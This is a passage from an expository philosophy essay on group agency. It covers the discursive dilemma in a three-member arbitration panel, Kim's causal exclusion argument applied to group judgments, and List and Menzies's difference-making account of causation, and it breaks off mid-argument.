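# Member substitution and the realization-insensitivity of group attitudes

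## What is a group attitude, and why might it cause nothing?

A group attitude is a judgment, goal or intention that people ascribe to a group as a whole. For example, a newspaper may report that the central bank expects inflation to fall, or a lawyer may tell a client that the appeal court regards a type of clause as void. Such statements can stay true for years while governors and judges come and go. Philosophers disagree about what they describe. On one view, they are shorthand for facts about the individual members. The political philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend the other view, that some organised groups are group agents, which form judgments and goals of their own and act on them.

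In *Group agency and social ontology*, a summary of his work with Pettit, List writes that good social science often has to ascribe intentional states, such as beliefs and desires, to groups. He adds that group agency has "individualistic" foundations, and neither he nor Pettit believes in a group spirit that exists apart from the members. The two claims are in tension. If the group's judgment is nothing more than the members and their organisation, it may be a mere by-product, and the members may do all the causing. Jaegwon Kim raised the same worry about thoughts and brains. An example of a small group will help show how it carries over to groups.

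### A panel of three

Suppose three arbitrators must decide whether a builder owes a client compensation. Let p be "the builder finished late" and q be "the contract made the finishing date binding". All three agree that the builder owes compensation exactly when p and q are both true. They judge as follows.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | yes | no | no |
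| Member 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The three members' rows together make up a profile, the full list of the members' individual attitudes or votes at one time. Although each member is consistent, a panel that adopted the majority view on every proposition would be inconsistent, because it would accept p, accept q, and reject "p and q".

An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into group attitudes. Majority voting on every proposition is one such rule, but on this profile it produces a contradiction, because the panel accepts p and accepts q, each by two votes to one, and rejects "p and q" by the same margin. Two familiar rules avoid this. Under the premise-based rule, the members vote on p and on q, and the panel draws whatever conclusion follows. Both premises pass, so the panel accepts "p and q" and orders the builder to pay, although only Member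 1 thinks the builder owes anything. Under the conclusion-based rule, the members vote only on "p and q". It fails, so the builder pays nothing, and the panel takes no position on p or q.

The mismatch can also run the other way. Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003) takes a case from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager, in which three judges decide on a retrial. The law requires a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess. Judge A accepts only the first ground, Judge B accepts only the second, and Judge C accepts neither. Two of the three judges support a retrial, but a two-to-one majority rejects each ground for it. The conclusion-based rule therefore leads to a retrial and the premise-based rule does not, because "or" joins the grounds here, whereas "and" joins them in the builder's case.

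In courts this goes by the name of the doctrinal paradox. Pettit generalises it to other groups as the discursive dilemma: a group that has to take a stand on several connected questions can follow its majority on each of them, or it can keep its judgments consistent, and on some profiles it cannot do both. Such profiles need not be common. Each arbitrator has four consistent ways of judging p and q, which makes 64 possible profiles for the panel. Majority voting on everything produces a contradiction in six of them, and all six are the table above with the members in a different order. (Real panels do not draw their opinions at random, so six in 64 is no forecast of how often the trouble arises.)

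### How the panel's judgment depends on its members

Philosophers say that the panel's judgment supervenes on its members. One level supervenes on another when nothing can differ at the higher level unless something differs at the lower. Closer To Truth's *Kim's Supervenience* quotes Kim's slogan for minds and bodies, "no mental difference without a physical difference." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a Mona Lisa produced by a dot-matrix printer. The dots on the page settle that it is the Mona Lisa, so nobody could alter the portrait without changing at least one dot.

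The panel's judgment supervenes in the same way, because the votes and the rule together determine it. The lower level must include the rule, since the same three people with the same opinions order payment under the premise-based rule and refuse it under the conclusion-based one.

*Group agency and supervenience* (List and Pettit 2006) argues that a rational group's view of a proposition cannot generally be determined by the members' views of that proposition alone. The panel, using the premise-based rule, is an example. In the table, the members' verdicts on "p and q" are yes, no, no, and the panel accepts "p and q". If Members 2 and 3 each rejected both p and q, the members' verdicts on "p and q" would still be yes, no, no, but p and q would each lose by two to one, and the panel would reject "p and q". The group verdict is therefore a function of the members' whole sets of judgments,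 not just their verdicts on "p and q". The 2008 reprint calls this relation "setwise" rather than "proposition-wise", and presents it as good news for individualists, since it means group agency is not mysterious.

The panel's judgment supervenes on its members' votes, but the votes do not supervene on the judgment, because different votes can produce the same judgment. The lower-level state that makes a higher-level state obtain on a given occasion is its realizer, and philosophers speak of multiple realization when many different realizers could produce the same higher-level state. Four of the eight possible votes on p give it a majority, as do four of the eight on q, so under the premise-based rule 16 of the 64 profiles lead the panel to accept that the builder owes compensation. These 16 include a unanimous panel and the divided panel in the table. Under the conclusion-based rule the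 number is ten. Someone who learns only that the panel found against the builder does not learn how any member voted.

Multiple realization came into this debate from functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains, pain is a state that tissue damage causes and that in turn causes groans, attempts at repair and the belief that one is in pain. Human, cat and octopus nerves could all fill that role in different ways. The variation can also occur within one creature over time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has liked a breakfast cereal since she was three, although the neural states behind her belief that it tastes good have changed slightly over the years. If being a judgment is likewise a matter of role, then a state of the arbitrators'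 panel that arises from deliberation on evidence, constrains the panel's later rulings and leads to orders plausibly counts as one. Functionalism is contested, and a critic who thinks judgment requires consciousness will reject this argument, but a functionalist can take "the panel judged" literally.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Kim, who taught for many years at Brown University and died in 2019, aimed his argument at nonreductive physicalism. Nonreductive physicalists hold that mental states depend wholly on physical states without being identical with them, and multiple realization is one of their main reasons for denying the identity. Take a sprained ankle. Call the pain M and its neural realizer P. The pain is followed by a wish for an ice pack, M*, whose neural realizer is P*. The argument then goes like this:

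1. Suppose that the pain M causes the wish M*.
2. The wish supervenes on P*. Given P*, the wish would be there whatever had happened earlier. So M can bring about the wish only by bringing about P*.
3. P* is a physical event, and every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Let that cause be P.
4. M is not identical with P.
5. No event has two sufficient causes at the same time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.
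6. This is not such a case.
7. So P causes P*, and P* settles the rest. M causes neither P* nor the wish.

The second step moves from causation between mental states to "downward" causation, from mind to brain. Campbell (2015), in *Does Same-Level Causation Entail Downward Causation?*, disputes this step. He denies that there is any tension between the pain causing the wish and the neural state determining that the wish is there. If he is right, the argument does not show that the pain causes anything in the brain.

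The third step rests on induction. Physicists have explained a vast range of physical events without needing a separate mental cause, so the remaining gaps in their explanations will probably not need one either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the no-gap argument. Neuroscientists' success in tracing behaviour to neural processes also supports this conclusion. The evidence is decent but falls short of proof, and philosophers who believe in emergent powers reject the conclusion.

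Most of the dispute is over steps five and six. If a match falls into the rubbish just as lightning strikes the roof, the house would still burn without one or the other, so this is genuine overdetermination. But it would be an extraordinary coincidence if two independent processes converged in this way every time anybody reached for an ice pack. Pain and its neural realizer also can't be separated as the match and the lightning can, because nobody could have the realizer without having the pain. Kim's opponents think this dependence means that the pain and its realizer don't compete as causes. When a boxer's fist moves a punching bag, his knuckles move it too, and nobody calls that a coincidence or denies that the fist is a cause. Kim replies that the principle applies precisely to pairs like this, where one candidate depends on the other. His defenders add that a mental state could accompany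 its realizer every time and still cause nothing, like a shadow.

A principle against two *sufficient* causes still allows an event to have a sufficient physical cause and a partial mental cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that ruling this out takes a stronger principle, on which an event with one sufficient cause has no other cause, even a partial one. The conclusion needs this stronger principle, which readers may hesitate to accept even if they find the weaker one obvious.

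As *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (2023) recounts, Kim himself believed that there are mental causes, and therefore gave up nonreductive physicalism. On his view, a particular pain is identical to a particular neural event, and it causes whatever that event causes.

### The same argument for groups

The argument threatens the causal power of any property, mental or not, that has many possible physical realizers. Biology and geology have many such properties. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, state the exclusion principle in a general form: if a higher-level property F supervenes on a property F* that is causally sufficient for G, then F cannot cause G.

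In the panel's case, F is the panel's judgment that the builder owes compensation, F* is the profile together with the premise-based rule, and G is the order to pay. F supervenes on F*, as the earlier votes showed. If F* is sufficient for the order, the principle implies that the panel's judgment did not cause the order, and that the members caused it by voting as they did under that rule.

Someone who applies this argument to a group needs a substitute for the third step, since members' attitudes are not the whole of physics. The natural substitute is that everything a group does has a sufficient cause in what individuals think and do. This has its own no-gap argument, since every order a panel has issued was drafted and signed by some person. But the votes alone are not sufficient for the order, because somebody has to count them and write down the result. If the chair tore up the ballots,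 the builder would keep his money. So the lower level has to include the people who carry out the rule and their willingness to do so, and some of these people, such as a clerk, may not be members. This repairs the argument but weakens the slogan that "the members did it all".

Kim's exclusion principle concerns only causes that occur at the same time, because it must allow ordinary chains in which one event causes a second and the second causes a third. Suppose the arbitrators vote in the morning and the panel's judgment comes into being only when the chair announces the result at noon. Then the votes cause the judgment, the judgment may go on to cause the order, and the principle does not apply. But this does little to avoid the problem. At noon the judgment is realized by the members' knowledge of the result and their readiness to abide by it, and the same argument can be made about the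 judgment and that realizer.

A more serious difficulty for the sceptic about groups is that the exclusion argument also applies to the members. Member 1's belief that the builder finished late is itself multiply realizable in neurons. If the members' beliefs exclude the panel's judgment as a cause, then neural states exclude the members' beliefs, chemical states exclude neural states, and so on down. Critics of Kim call this the generalization problem, and some add that if physics has no bottom level, causal power drains away altogether. The sceptic therefore cannot use exclusion alone to show that only the members' beliefs caused the order.

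Kim replied that mental and neural properties compete as causes because they belong to the same thing, whereas a whole and its parts are different things. A ten-kilogram table makes a scale read ten kilograms, which neither its six-kilogram top nor its four-kilogram pedestal could do alone, so neither part competes with the table. By the same reasoning, the panel's judgment does not compete with Member 1's vote. Critics answered that the top and the pedestal together make the scale read ten kilograms. Likewise, the panel's judgment competes with the whole profile of votes rather than with any single vote, and Kim's reply does not remove that competition.

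His other reply was that the weight of the table is identical to the combined weight of its parts, so there is one cause and nothing to exclude. The philosopher Ned Block objected that wholes survive a change of parts. A bicycle is still the same bicycle after its front tyre is replaced with one of another make, which would be hard to explain if the bicycle were identical with its original collection of parts. A panel that replaces an arbitrator raises the same question.

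### Existence, reduction and causation

People arguing about group attitudes often conflate three questions: whether the attitudes exist, whether they reduce to the attitudes of members, and whether they cause anything. Answering one does not settle the others.

Sceptics about the existence of group attitudes hold that the phrase "the panel's judgment" refers to nothing except people and their votes. Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, argues for dropping group agency from social explanation because groups consist of individuals who interact strategically. Kim's argument does not by itself support the sceptical position, since a state that causes nothing may still exist, as a shadow does. Concluding that group attitudes do not exist requires a further premise, the Eleatic Principle, that to exist is to have causal powers. Many philosophers accept this principle, but anyone who relies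 on it should state it.

Reduction comes in at least two forms. One identifies the panel's judgment on each occasion with the votes cast on that occasion, counted by the panel's rule. The judgment then causes whatever the votes cause. But Kim accepted that, on the same approach to pain, human pain and octopus pain are different properties that share a name. Likewise, judgments reached through different sets of votes are different judgments, even when the panel rules the same way. On this view, there is strictly no single judgment for the panel to keep when its members change their minds.

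The other form of reduction is explanatory. It holds if facts about the members would let someone predict and explain everything the group does. List and Pettit defend what they call non-redundant realism, the view that facts about group agents are not readily reducible to facts about individuals. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) contends that their central argument for this view is invalid, and the doubt whether group attitudes add anything should be considered separately. In the panel example, anyone can work out the verdict in seconds from the full profile and the rule, but not from the members' opinions on the verdict alone.

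The discursive dilemma does not settle whether group attitudes cause anything. The panel orders a payment that two of its three members think the builder does not owe, which can make the order seem to be the panel's doing rather than the members'. But the profile of votes and the rule completely determine the order. Someone who accepts the exclusion principle can grant every detail of the case and still say that the individual votes, combined by the rule, caused the order. The principle requires only that the order depend on the votes and the rule, however complicated that dependence is.

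There is also a middle position between full causation and idleness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Frank Jackson and Pettit, writing around 1990, distinguished causal efficacy from causal relevance. On their account, the lower-level property produces the effect, and the higher-level property helps explain it because some lower-level property or other realizes the higher-level one. Applied to the panel, this would make the judgment relevant to the order without making it the cause. Critics regard such relevance as second best. List and Menzies seek more than relevance by treating a cause as something that makes a difference to its effect. On that account, they argue, whether the exclusion principle holds is a contingent matter. In the builder's case, the answer would depend partly on whether he would still have had to pay had the arbitrators voted a little differently.

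## What can change among the members while the group attitude stays the same?

Suppose that after the panel has found against the builder, an arbitrator retires, or one of them changes her mind, or the panel adopts a different voting rule. The panel's judgment that the builder owes compensation may survive each change, but for different reasons. List and Pettit treat the three changes differently in their 2006 paper on supervenience and their 2011 book *Group Agency*. They hold that a group can remain the same group while its members come and go, and that the members' views on a question do not settle the group's view on that question. They also stress how much the voting rule matters, since two groups whose members hold identical attitudes can reach different judgments under different rules. So they do not claim that a group attitude generally survives a change of rule, and anyone who wants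 to make that claim has to work out when it is true.

### A new arbitrator on the same panel

In *Group Agency*, List and Pettit distinguish groups from mere collections. The people in a subway carriage form a mere collection, which becomes a different collection as soon as somebody gets off. A university or a nation is a group because it can stay the same one while its people change. The arbitrators' panel is also a group, so it can stay the same panel when Member 1 retires and a newcomer takes the seat.

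Whether this is right depends partly on what kind of thing a group is. The simplest theory treats a group as a mathematical set. A set is nothing beyond its elements, so the set of Members 1, 2 and 3 is not the set of Members 2, 3 and 4. On this theory, the panel ended when Member 1 retired, and a different panel took over its files. The theory also has trouble with groups that have the same members. If the same three people also make up a chess club, one set would be both the panel and the club, although the club can disband while the panel continues.

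Someone who thinks groups are sets can repair the first problem by pairing each date with the set of people serving on that date, and then identifying the panel with the whole list of pairs. Turnover is now part of the list, so it no longer produces a new panel. But a list with one different entry is a different list, so if the appointing body had picked somebody else to replace Member 1, there would have been a different panel all along. The repaired theory therefore implies that the panel could not have had other members. This is a serious drawback in a debate about causes, where people often want to know what a group would have done with other members.

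Another theory treats the panel as a sum, an object whose parts are the members. A wall can survive the replacement of a brick, but philosophers usually define sums so that different parts make a different sum. The sum of Members 1, 2 and 3 also still exists after the retirement, because all three people do, even though they no longer make up the panel. And if Member 1's left hand is part of Member 1, it is also part of the sum, but it is odd to call a hand part of a panel.

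Accounts that treat groups as structures do better here. On these accounts, the panel consists of connected positions, such as a chair and two ordinary seats, along with whoever fills them. The panel can survive new people taking the seats, and it counts as a different group from the chess club because their positions differ. But a panel that grows from three seats to five has changed its structure, and so, arguably, has a panel that drops the premise-based rule. The structuralist therefore has to say which features a panel can lose. If the voting rule is essential, no panel survives a change of rule, so it makes no sense to ask whether its judgments do.

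List and Pettit can leave most of this open, because whether groups can be agents is a different question from whether groups exist and what sort of entity they are, as Kang (2015) points out in *Can Groups Be Agents?* They need only the claim that the panel is not identical with its current collection of members. Ordinary practice supports this claim, since nobody thinks that an appeal court's pending cases lapse when a judge retires. A sceptic might answer that lawyers merely treat one collection of judges as if it were the previous one, as a legal convenience. Examples from legal practice probably can't defeat that answer on their own.

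A panel can change its judgment while remaining the same panel, as when a court overrules itself. When a new member replaces an old one, the effect on the panel's judgment depends on the newcomer's views, the voting rule, and whether the panel votes again.

### Why the panel cannot follow its members question by question

The argument about opinions starts from the definition of an agent in *Group Agency*. As Kang sets it out, an agent is a system with states that represent its surroundings, states that specify how it wants them to be, and the capacity to act so that its surroundings match what it wants. Its attitudes must also fit the facts, its actions and one another, and this last requirement causes the difficulty for groups.

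Majority voting on every proposition violates it in the builder's case. One might hope that some cleverer rule avoids the problem while still letting the members' votes on each proposition settle the panel's view of that proposition. List and Pettit proved that no rule does, given four conditions:

1. The rule works for every profile in which each member is consistent.
2. The panel takes a consistent position on everything, accepting each proposition or its negation.
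3. All members count equally.
4. The panel's view of a proposition depends only on the members' views of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

For three arbitrators, the proof is short. By the third condition, only the number of votes matters, so two votes out of three are either enough for the panel to accept a proposition or not enough.

Suppose two votes are enough for the panel to accept a claim. In the builder's case, p and q each have two votes, so the panel accepts both. But Members 2 and 3 each think that p and q are not both true, so the panel accepts that too, and its views contradict each other.

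Now suppose two votes are not enough. Then the panel does not accept p, and because it must take a position, it accepts "not p". For the same reason, it accepts "not q". It also does not accept "not both", which has only two votes, so it must accept "p and q", which again produces a contradiction.

No choice of threshold solves the problem, so the panel has to give up one of the conditions. Which one it gives up affects how well its judgment holds up when its members change. If the panel drops equal weight and lets Member 1 decide everything, its verdicts survive any change in Members 2 and 3 but no relevant change in Member 1. If it no longer takes a position on every question, it can use the conclusion-based rule, but then it has no view about whether the builder finished late. List and Pettit prefer the premise-based rule, which abandons the fourth condition.

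In their book, List and Pettit call the resulting relation holistic supervenience, because the members' whole sets of attitudes together determine the group's whole set. Their 2006 paper calls it "setwise". The proof above explains why they wrote in the paper only that the members' views on a proposition do not "generally" reveal the group's view of it. A rule can work proposition by proposition when the questions are unconnected, or when the members happen to agree enough, but it cannot do so for every profile once the questions are connected as they are here.

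Kang also reports two degrees in which a group's view can be independent of its members' views on the same question. It has weak autonomy when the members' views are not sufficient to determine it, and strong autonomy when they are not even necessary. Under the premise-based rule, the panel's view of "p and q" has both. The members' own verdicts on "p and q" can leave the ruling open, and the panel could reach its conclusion even if no member had ever thought about "p and q". Two members who accept "p and q" do guarantee the order, because each must also accept p and accept q, but two members who reject it do not guarantee a ruling either way.

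### Different opinions, same verdict

Holistic supervenience does not by itself imply that a group judgment can stay the same when members change their opinions. A rule that assigned a different set of group attitudes to every profile would satisfy it, and under such a rule any change in the members' attitudes would change the group's. Kang writes that multiple realizability comes with supervenience, but this is Kang's interpretation of the book, and strictly the conclusion needs a further fact. The panel has 64 possible profiles but only four consistent ways of judging p and q, so many profiles must lead to the same judgment. Under the premise-based rule, 16 profiles lead to each way of judging. Replying to critics in 2012, List and Pettit themselves said that a group's beliefs can arise in a variety of ways.

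The 16 profiles behind the order to pay are not equally secure. Take one of them, pick one member, and give that member any of the three other consistent ways of judging p and q. There are nine such changes for each profile. (For this purpose it makes no difference whether the member has had second thoughts or a successor with other opinions has taken the seat.)

| How the three members judge | Number of profiles | Changes, out of nine, that leave the order standing |
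|---|---|---|
| All three accept both p and q | 1 | 9 |
| Two accept both, the third accepts only one | 6 | 5 |
| Two accept both, the third accepts neither | 3 | 3 |
| One accepts both, one accepts only p, one accepts only q | 6 | 2 |

Across all 16 profiles, the order survives 60 of the 144 changes, a little over 40 percent. A unanimous panel's order survives any single replacement. The divided panel makes the best case for group agency because most of its members disagree with its order, but that order is also the one a single replacement is most likely to overturn. Any change to Member 1's opinion there overturns it.

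The count also depends on which attitude has to stay the same. Under the premise-based rule, the panel orders payment only when it accepts both p and q, so if that verdict stays the same, so do the reasons for it. A refusal can rest on three different combinations of judgments. In 16 profiles the panel thinks that the builder was late but the date did not bind him, in another 16 that the date bound him but he was on time, and in the last 16 that he was on time and the date did not bind him. A panel could therefore replace members repeatedly, refuse compensation every time, and change its reasons each time. Its verdict would stay the same, but its whole set of attitudes would not, and holistic supervenience concerns the whole set.

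All this assumes that every member votes on every premise. Groups often divide the work, and List and Pettit allow for this with their distributed premise-based procedure. Their example in *Group Agency* is a panel of three experts on global warming, who have to judge whether carbon dioxide emissions exceed a certain threshold, whether emissions above that threshold would raise temperatures by at least 1.5 degrees over three decades, and so whether temperatures will rise by that much. Expert 1 accepts both premises, Expert 2 accepts only the first, and Expert 3 accepts only the second. In Kang's version, Expert 2 alone judges the emissions, Experts 1 and 3 judge their effect, and the panel predicts the warming.

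If Experts 2 and 3 trade jobs, the panel loses the basis for its forecast, because Expert 3 rejects the claim about emissions. The group's judgment changes even though its members and their opinions stay the same. Under ordinary majority voting on the premises, the trade would make no difference. So to assess a claim that a group's judgment would survive a reshuffle of its members, one has to know whether the group treats their votes interchangeably.

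### A new rule for the same opinions

The panel could also keep the same three arbitrators, with the same opinions, but switch from the premise-based rule to the conclusion-based rule. Sixteen profiles produced an order to pay under the old rule. In ten of these, at least two members accept "p and q", so the panel still orders payment. In the other six, only one member accepts "p and q", so the builder keeps his money. These six profiles generate the discursive dilemma.

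When the panel switches from the conclusion-based rule to the premise-based rule, all ten of its orders to pay stand, since two members who accept "p and q" form a majority for each premise. Six of its 54 refusals, however, become orders to pay. When the panel switches in the other direction, all 48 of its refusals stand.

Even in the ten favourable profiles, the panel keeps only its judgment that the builder owes compensation, because under the conclusion-based rule it no longer takes a position on p or q. If the panel switched to majority voting on every proposition instead, it would keep all three judgments in those ten profiles but contradict itself in the other six.

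Ten out of 16 may sound like a reasonable survival rate, but the rate falls as the panel grows. The same reasoning for panels of five and seven gives these numbers:

| Members | Possible profiles | Order to pay under the premise-based rule | Of these, still an order under the conclusion-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 64 | 16 | 10 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 256 | 106 |
| 7 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 1,156 |

The share drops from about 63 percent to 41 percent and then to 28 percent. A larger panel has many more ways to form one majority for p and a different majority for q, with too few people in both.

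Real panels may keep their verdicts more often than these figures suggest, because arbitrators who hear the same witnesses and read the same contract will often agree, and a unanimous panel reaches the same verdict under either rule. But the figures also assume that members go on voting as before, and some might vote strategically once they know the new rule. In actual committees, too, the order to pay survives this change of rule when enough members who support one premise also support the other.

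### Lasting through time and having alternatives

A judgment can last because the members have committed to it, whatever they now think. Suppose the panel votes on p in January and on q in February, and each passes by two votes to one, as before. In March it has to decide on compensation. Member 1, the only arbitrator who thought the builder owed anything, has retired and been replaced by Member 4, who rejects both p and q. Nobody on the panel now thinks the builder owes compensation. If the panel reopens both questions, it rejects each by two votes to one and refuses the claim. If it stands by its January and February rulings, it orders the builder to pay.

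Pettit discusses this kind of pressure in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*. He argues that any group that avows purposes will face the discursive dilemma and will have to resolve it by imposing "the discipline of reason" on the group rather than on each member separately. He calls such groups social integrates. Purposes matter because a group that announces one has to act on it later, when new questions have come up and perhaps new people have joined. It cannot pursue the purpose for long if it lets each new majority ignore what the group has already decided.

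In the March example, the record of the two rulings and the members' readiness to abide by them together realize the panel's judgment. The order does not come from any of the 16 profiles, and the current members' opinions would produce a refusal under either rule. The panel's judgment has therefore outlasted the opinions that first produced it, and a researcher who looked only at the current members' opinions would predict the wrong outcome.

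Whether a group attitude survives later changes among the members is a separate question from how many profiles could have realized it at one time. When philosophers say that 16 profiles could each have led to the order, they are talking about how the vote might have gone on the day. Suppose instead that a panel orders payment only if all three members accept both p and q. Only one of the 64 profiles leads to an order, yet the panel's successors may uphold that order for decades out of respect for precedent. Conversely, a panel with 16 ways of reaching the same verdict may reach a different one the next day if it reopens its cases every morning.

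Commitments over time also challenge the idea that a group's attitudes are a function of its members' attitudes. Kang argues that List and Pettit face a dilemma: either there is no such function, or there is one only under a condition in which its outputs are not attitudes that the group has as an agent. The March example gives some support to the first option. The premise-based rule, applied to the current members' opinions on p and q, produces a refusal, but the panel's standing judgment is that the builder must pay.

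*Group doxastic rationality need not supervene on individual rationality* (2006), a reply to List and Pettit in the same journal issue, raises a related doubt on empirical grounds, questioning whether a group's rationality has to supervene on its members' rationality even setwise. ("Doxastic" means "having to do with belief".) The reply suggests that systematic feedback between the group's rationality and some of the members' behavioural dispositions is probably enough to make group agency unmysterious. A simple example might be a panel whose rulings shape how its members behave, and whose members' behaviour keeps the rulings in force.

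List and Pettit could respond that the group's attitudes also depend on how the members voted in January and February, and on their present willingness to follow those votes. The panel's judgment would then depend entirely on facts about individuals. This seems a reasonable repair, and it keeps the individualism that they want. But the relevant facts would include much more than a single profile, and the figure of 16 profiles would describe only a panel that is voting for the first time.

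The arbitrators' judgment could persist through changes of members, and have many possible realizers, without causing anything. List, in work with Menzies and Spiekermann, takes survival under changes of realizer as a sign of causation, but that argument needs a further premise about what causes are. The arbitrators' average age shows why the premise is needed. The average can stay at sixty when one arbitrator retires and another arrives, and countless combinations of ages would produce it, but nobody concludes that it made the builder pay.

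## When does surviving such changes make the group attitude a cause?

The panel ordered the builder to pay because it judged that he owed compensation. Without that judgment it would have ordered nothing, but it would still have ordered payment if the arbitrators' average age had been 59, so their average age was not a cause. List and Menzies define causes by comparisons of this kind, and they use this definition to work out when a higher-level state is a cause, when its realizer is one, and when both are.

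### The pigeon's two conditionals

The starting point is the philosopher Stephen Yablo's example of a pigeon, which he used to show that causes can be too narrow or too broad. In the version in The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021), a pigeon named Sophie has been trained to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. "Because it was scarlet" is too narrow an explanation, since Sophie would have pecked at any other shade of red. "Because it was coloured" is too broad, since she would have ignored a blue target. "Because it was red" avoids both problems, and Yablo calls such a cause proportional to its effect.

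Yablo, in *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, makes the idea precise with a relation he calls screening off. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been there without the second. Red screens off scarlet, because Sophie would have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet. Yablo uses "part" in a special sense, in which being red is part of being scarlet. On his principle, nothing that is merely part of a cause may screen it off, and the cause must screen off anything it is merely part of. So if a person would still have winced had a different brain state realized the pain, the pain is a better candidate for the cause of the wince than the actual brain state is.

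List and Menzies keep Yablo's verdicts but not his definition, because it treats pain as related to a brain state in the way that red is related to scarlet. Nothing could possibly be scarlet without being red, but many physicalists think that a brain state guarantees pain only in worlds whose physical laws are like ours. So List and Menzies look for a definition that does not depend on how the two levels are connected. On their account, the presence of F is a difference-making cause of the presence of G when two conditionals are true:

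- F □→ G: if F were present, G would be present.
- ¬F □→ ¬G: if F were absent, G would be absent.

Here □→ means "if ... were the case, ... would be the case", and ¬ means "not". *My brain made me do it* (List and Menzies 2017) calls these the positive and negative conditionals. The redness of Sophie's target passes both. That it was scarlet passes the positive conditional but fails the negative one, because if the target had not been scarlet, it would probably have been another shade of red, and she would still have pecked. That it was coloured fails the positive conditional. The positive conditional rules out causes that are too broad, and the negative one rules out causes that are too narrow.

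In List and Menzies's second example, a drug comes in doses of 0, 50, 100, 150 and 200 milligrams, and any regular dose of 150 or more cures the patient. A patient takes 150 milligrams and recovers. Taking more than 50 milligrams fails the positive conditional, because 100 milligrams would not have cured him. Taking exactly 150 milligrams fails the negative conditional, because 200 would also have cured him. The difference-making cause of his recovery is taking at least 150 milligrams.

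The same test separates the panel's judgment from the fact that its average age is sixty, which fails the negative conditional. The judgment satisfies both conditionals as long as the clerks carry out whatever the panel decides and would not have ordered payment by themselves.

Their main example from real science is a study in which Richard Andersen and his colleagues at Caltech recorded individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for particular targets. From these recordings, the team's program predicted which of eight targets a monkey would reach for with 67.5 percent accuracy, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. The signals were average firing rates, and very different sequences of firing can have the same average, so a monkey's intention to reach for a piece of fruit has many possible realizers.

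List and Menzies conclude that the intention caused the reach and that the exact pattern of firing did not. They reason that if that pattern had been absent, another would have realized the same intention, and the monkey would still have reached. This assumption is plausible, but the prediction score alone does not establish it. They acknowledge this and try to justify the assumption later in the paper.

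### Which possibilities are nearest

To know whether Sophie would have pecked at a target that was not scarlet, one has to know which other targets to consider. List and Menzies take their method from the philosopher David Lewis. They imagine all the possible worlds, meaning all the complete ways things might have gone, arranged in nested spheres around the actual world. The closer a sphere is to the centre, the more its worlds resemble the actual one. To evaluate P □→ Q, find the smallest sphere that contains any world where P is true, and look at all the P-worlds in that sphere. If Q is true in every one of them, the conditional is true. In symbols, let w be the actual world and let min_P(w) be that smallest sphere. Then the nearest P-worlds are

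f_P(w) = min_P(w) ∩ P,

and P □→ Q is true at w when f_P(w) ⊆ Q.

Several worlds can be equally near, and a single exception among them makes the conditional false. If crimson, vermilion and blue targets were all equally likely replacements for the scarlet one, it would be true neither that Sophie would have pecked if the target had not been scarlet nor that she would have refrained, since she would peck at the crimson and vermilion targets but not the blue one.

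Lewis held that the innermost sphere contains only the actual world, since nothing resembles a world as closely as it resembles itself. But then the positive conditional is true whenever F and G are both actually present, because the only nearest F-world is the actual one. "The target was coloured" would satisfy the positive conditional just because the target was coloured and Sophie pecked. It would also satisfy the negative conditional, since she would not have pecked at a colourless target, and so it would count as a cause. List and Menzies avoid this by allowing the innermost sphere to contain other worlds besides the actual one, a condition known as weak centring. If one of these worlds has a blue target, the positive conditional for "coloured" is false.

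They give further reasons for the change. Lewis accepted that some differences between worlds should not matter, and worlds that differ from ours only in such ways belong in the innermost sphere. His rule also makes the validity of an inference depend on whether the condition in its conclusion comes true. "If I stirred sugar into my tea, it would taste sweet" does not imply "If I stirred sugar and castor oil into my tea, it would taste sweet", but on Lewis's rule the inference is valid whenever somebody stirs in both. People use such conditionals to decide what to do before they know which conditions will come true, so it would be strange for the logic to change afterwards.

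A wider innermost sphere also fits how people talk about causes. Lewis imagined writing a recommendation letter that wins one person a job. Another candidate then takes a job in a distant city, meets her husband there and has descendants, one of whom eventually dies. If Lewis had not written the letter, that descendant would never have existed or died. Yet people hesitate to say that the letter caused the death. The philosopher James Woodward attributes this hesitation to the fragility of the chain. The woman might have left a party before meeting her husband, for example. A gunshot at point-blank range, by contrast, would have killed the victim under almost any ordinary variation in the circumstances. Woodward treats this robustness as something people want in addition to the two conditionals, whereas List and Menzies build it into the positive conditional.

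Woodward thinks the choice of which variations to allow depends on context and discipline. Economists sometimes require a causal relation to hold when people's information changes, and geneticists usually require one to hold when the environment changes. List and Menzies take no position on which variations to allow in general, so their definition cannot be applied to a group until somebody specifies which changes among its members count as small.

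### When the higher level and its realizer are both causes

If causes are defined this way, Kim's exclusion principle, as List and Menzies state it, is false. The target's being scarlet is sufficient for the peck, and its redness supervenes on its being scarlet, but its redness is still a cause. In their 2017 paper, List and Menzies give an example that doesn't involve a mind, in which a flask breaks because the water inside it is boiling. The exact arrangement and motion of the molecules is sufficient for the break, but if the molecules had been moving slightly differently, the water would still have been boiling and the flask would still have broken. So the difference-making cause is the boiling rather than the exact state of the molecules. Kim, who thought of causes as producing their effects, would not have accepted this as a counterexample.

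A defender of the exclusion principle might say that the trouble comes from comparing sufficiency at one level with causation at the other. A man's taking a contraceptive pill is sufficient for his not becoming pregnant, but it makes no difference to whether he does. List and Menzies therefore revise the principle to use difference-making causation at both levels. On the revised version, if F* supervenes on a distinct property F, then F and F* do not both cause the same effect G.

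This version survives the pigeon and the flask, since in each case only one candidate passes both conditionals. To find out whether it is always true, suppose that M is a higher-level state, N is the realizer it actually has, and B is the effect. For M and N both to cause B, four conditionals have to be true:

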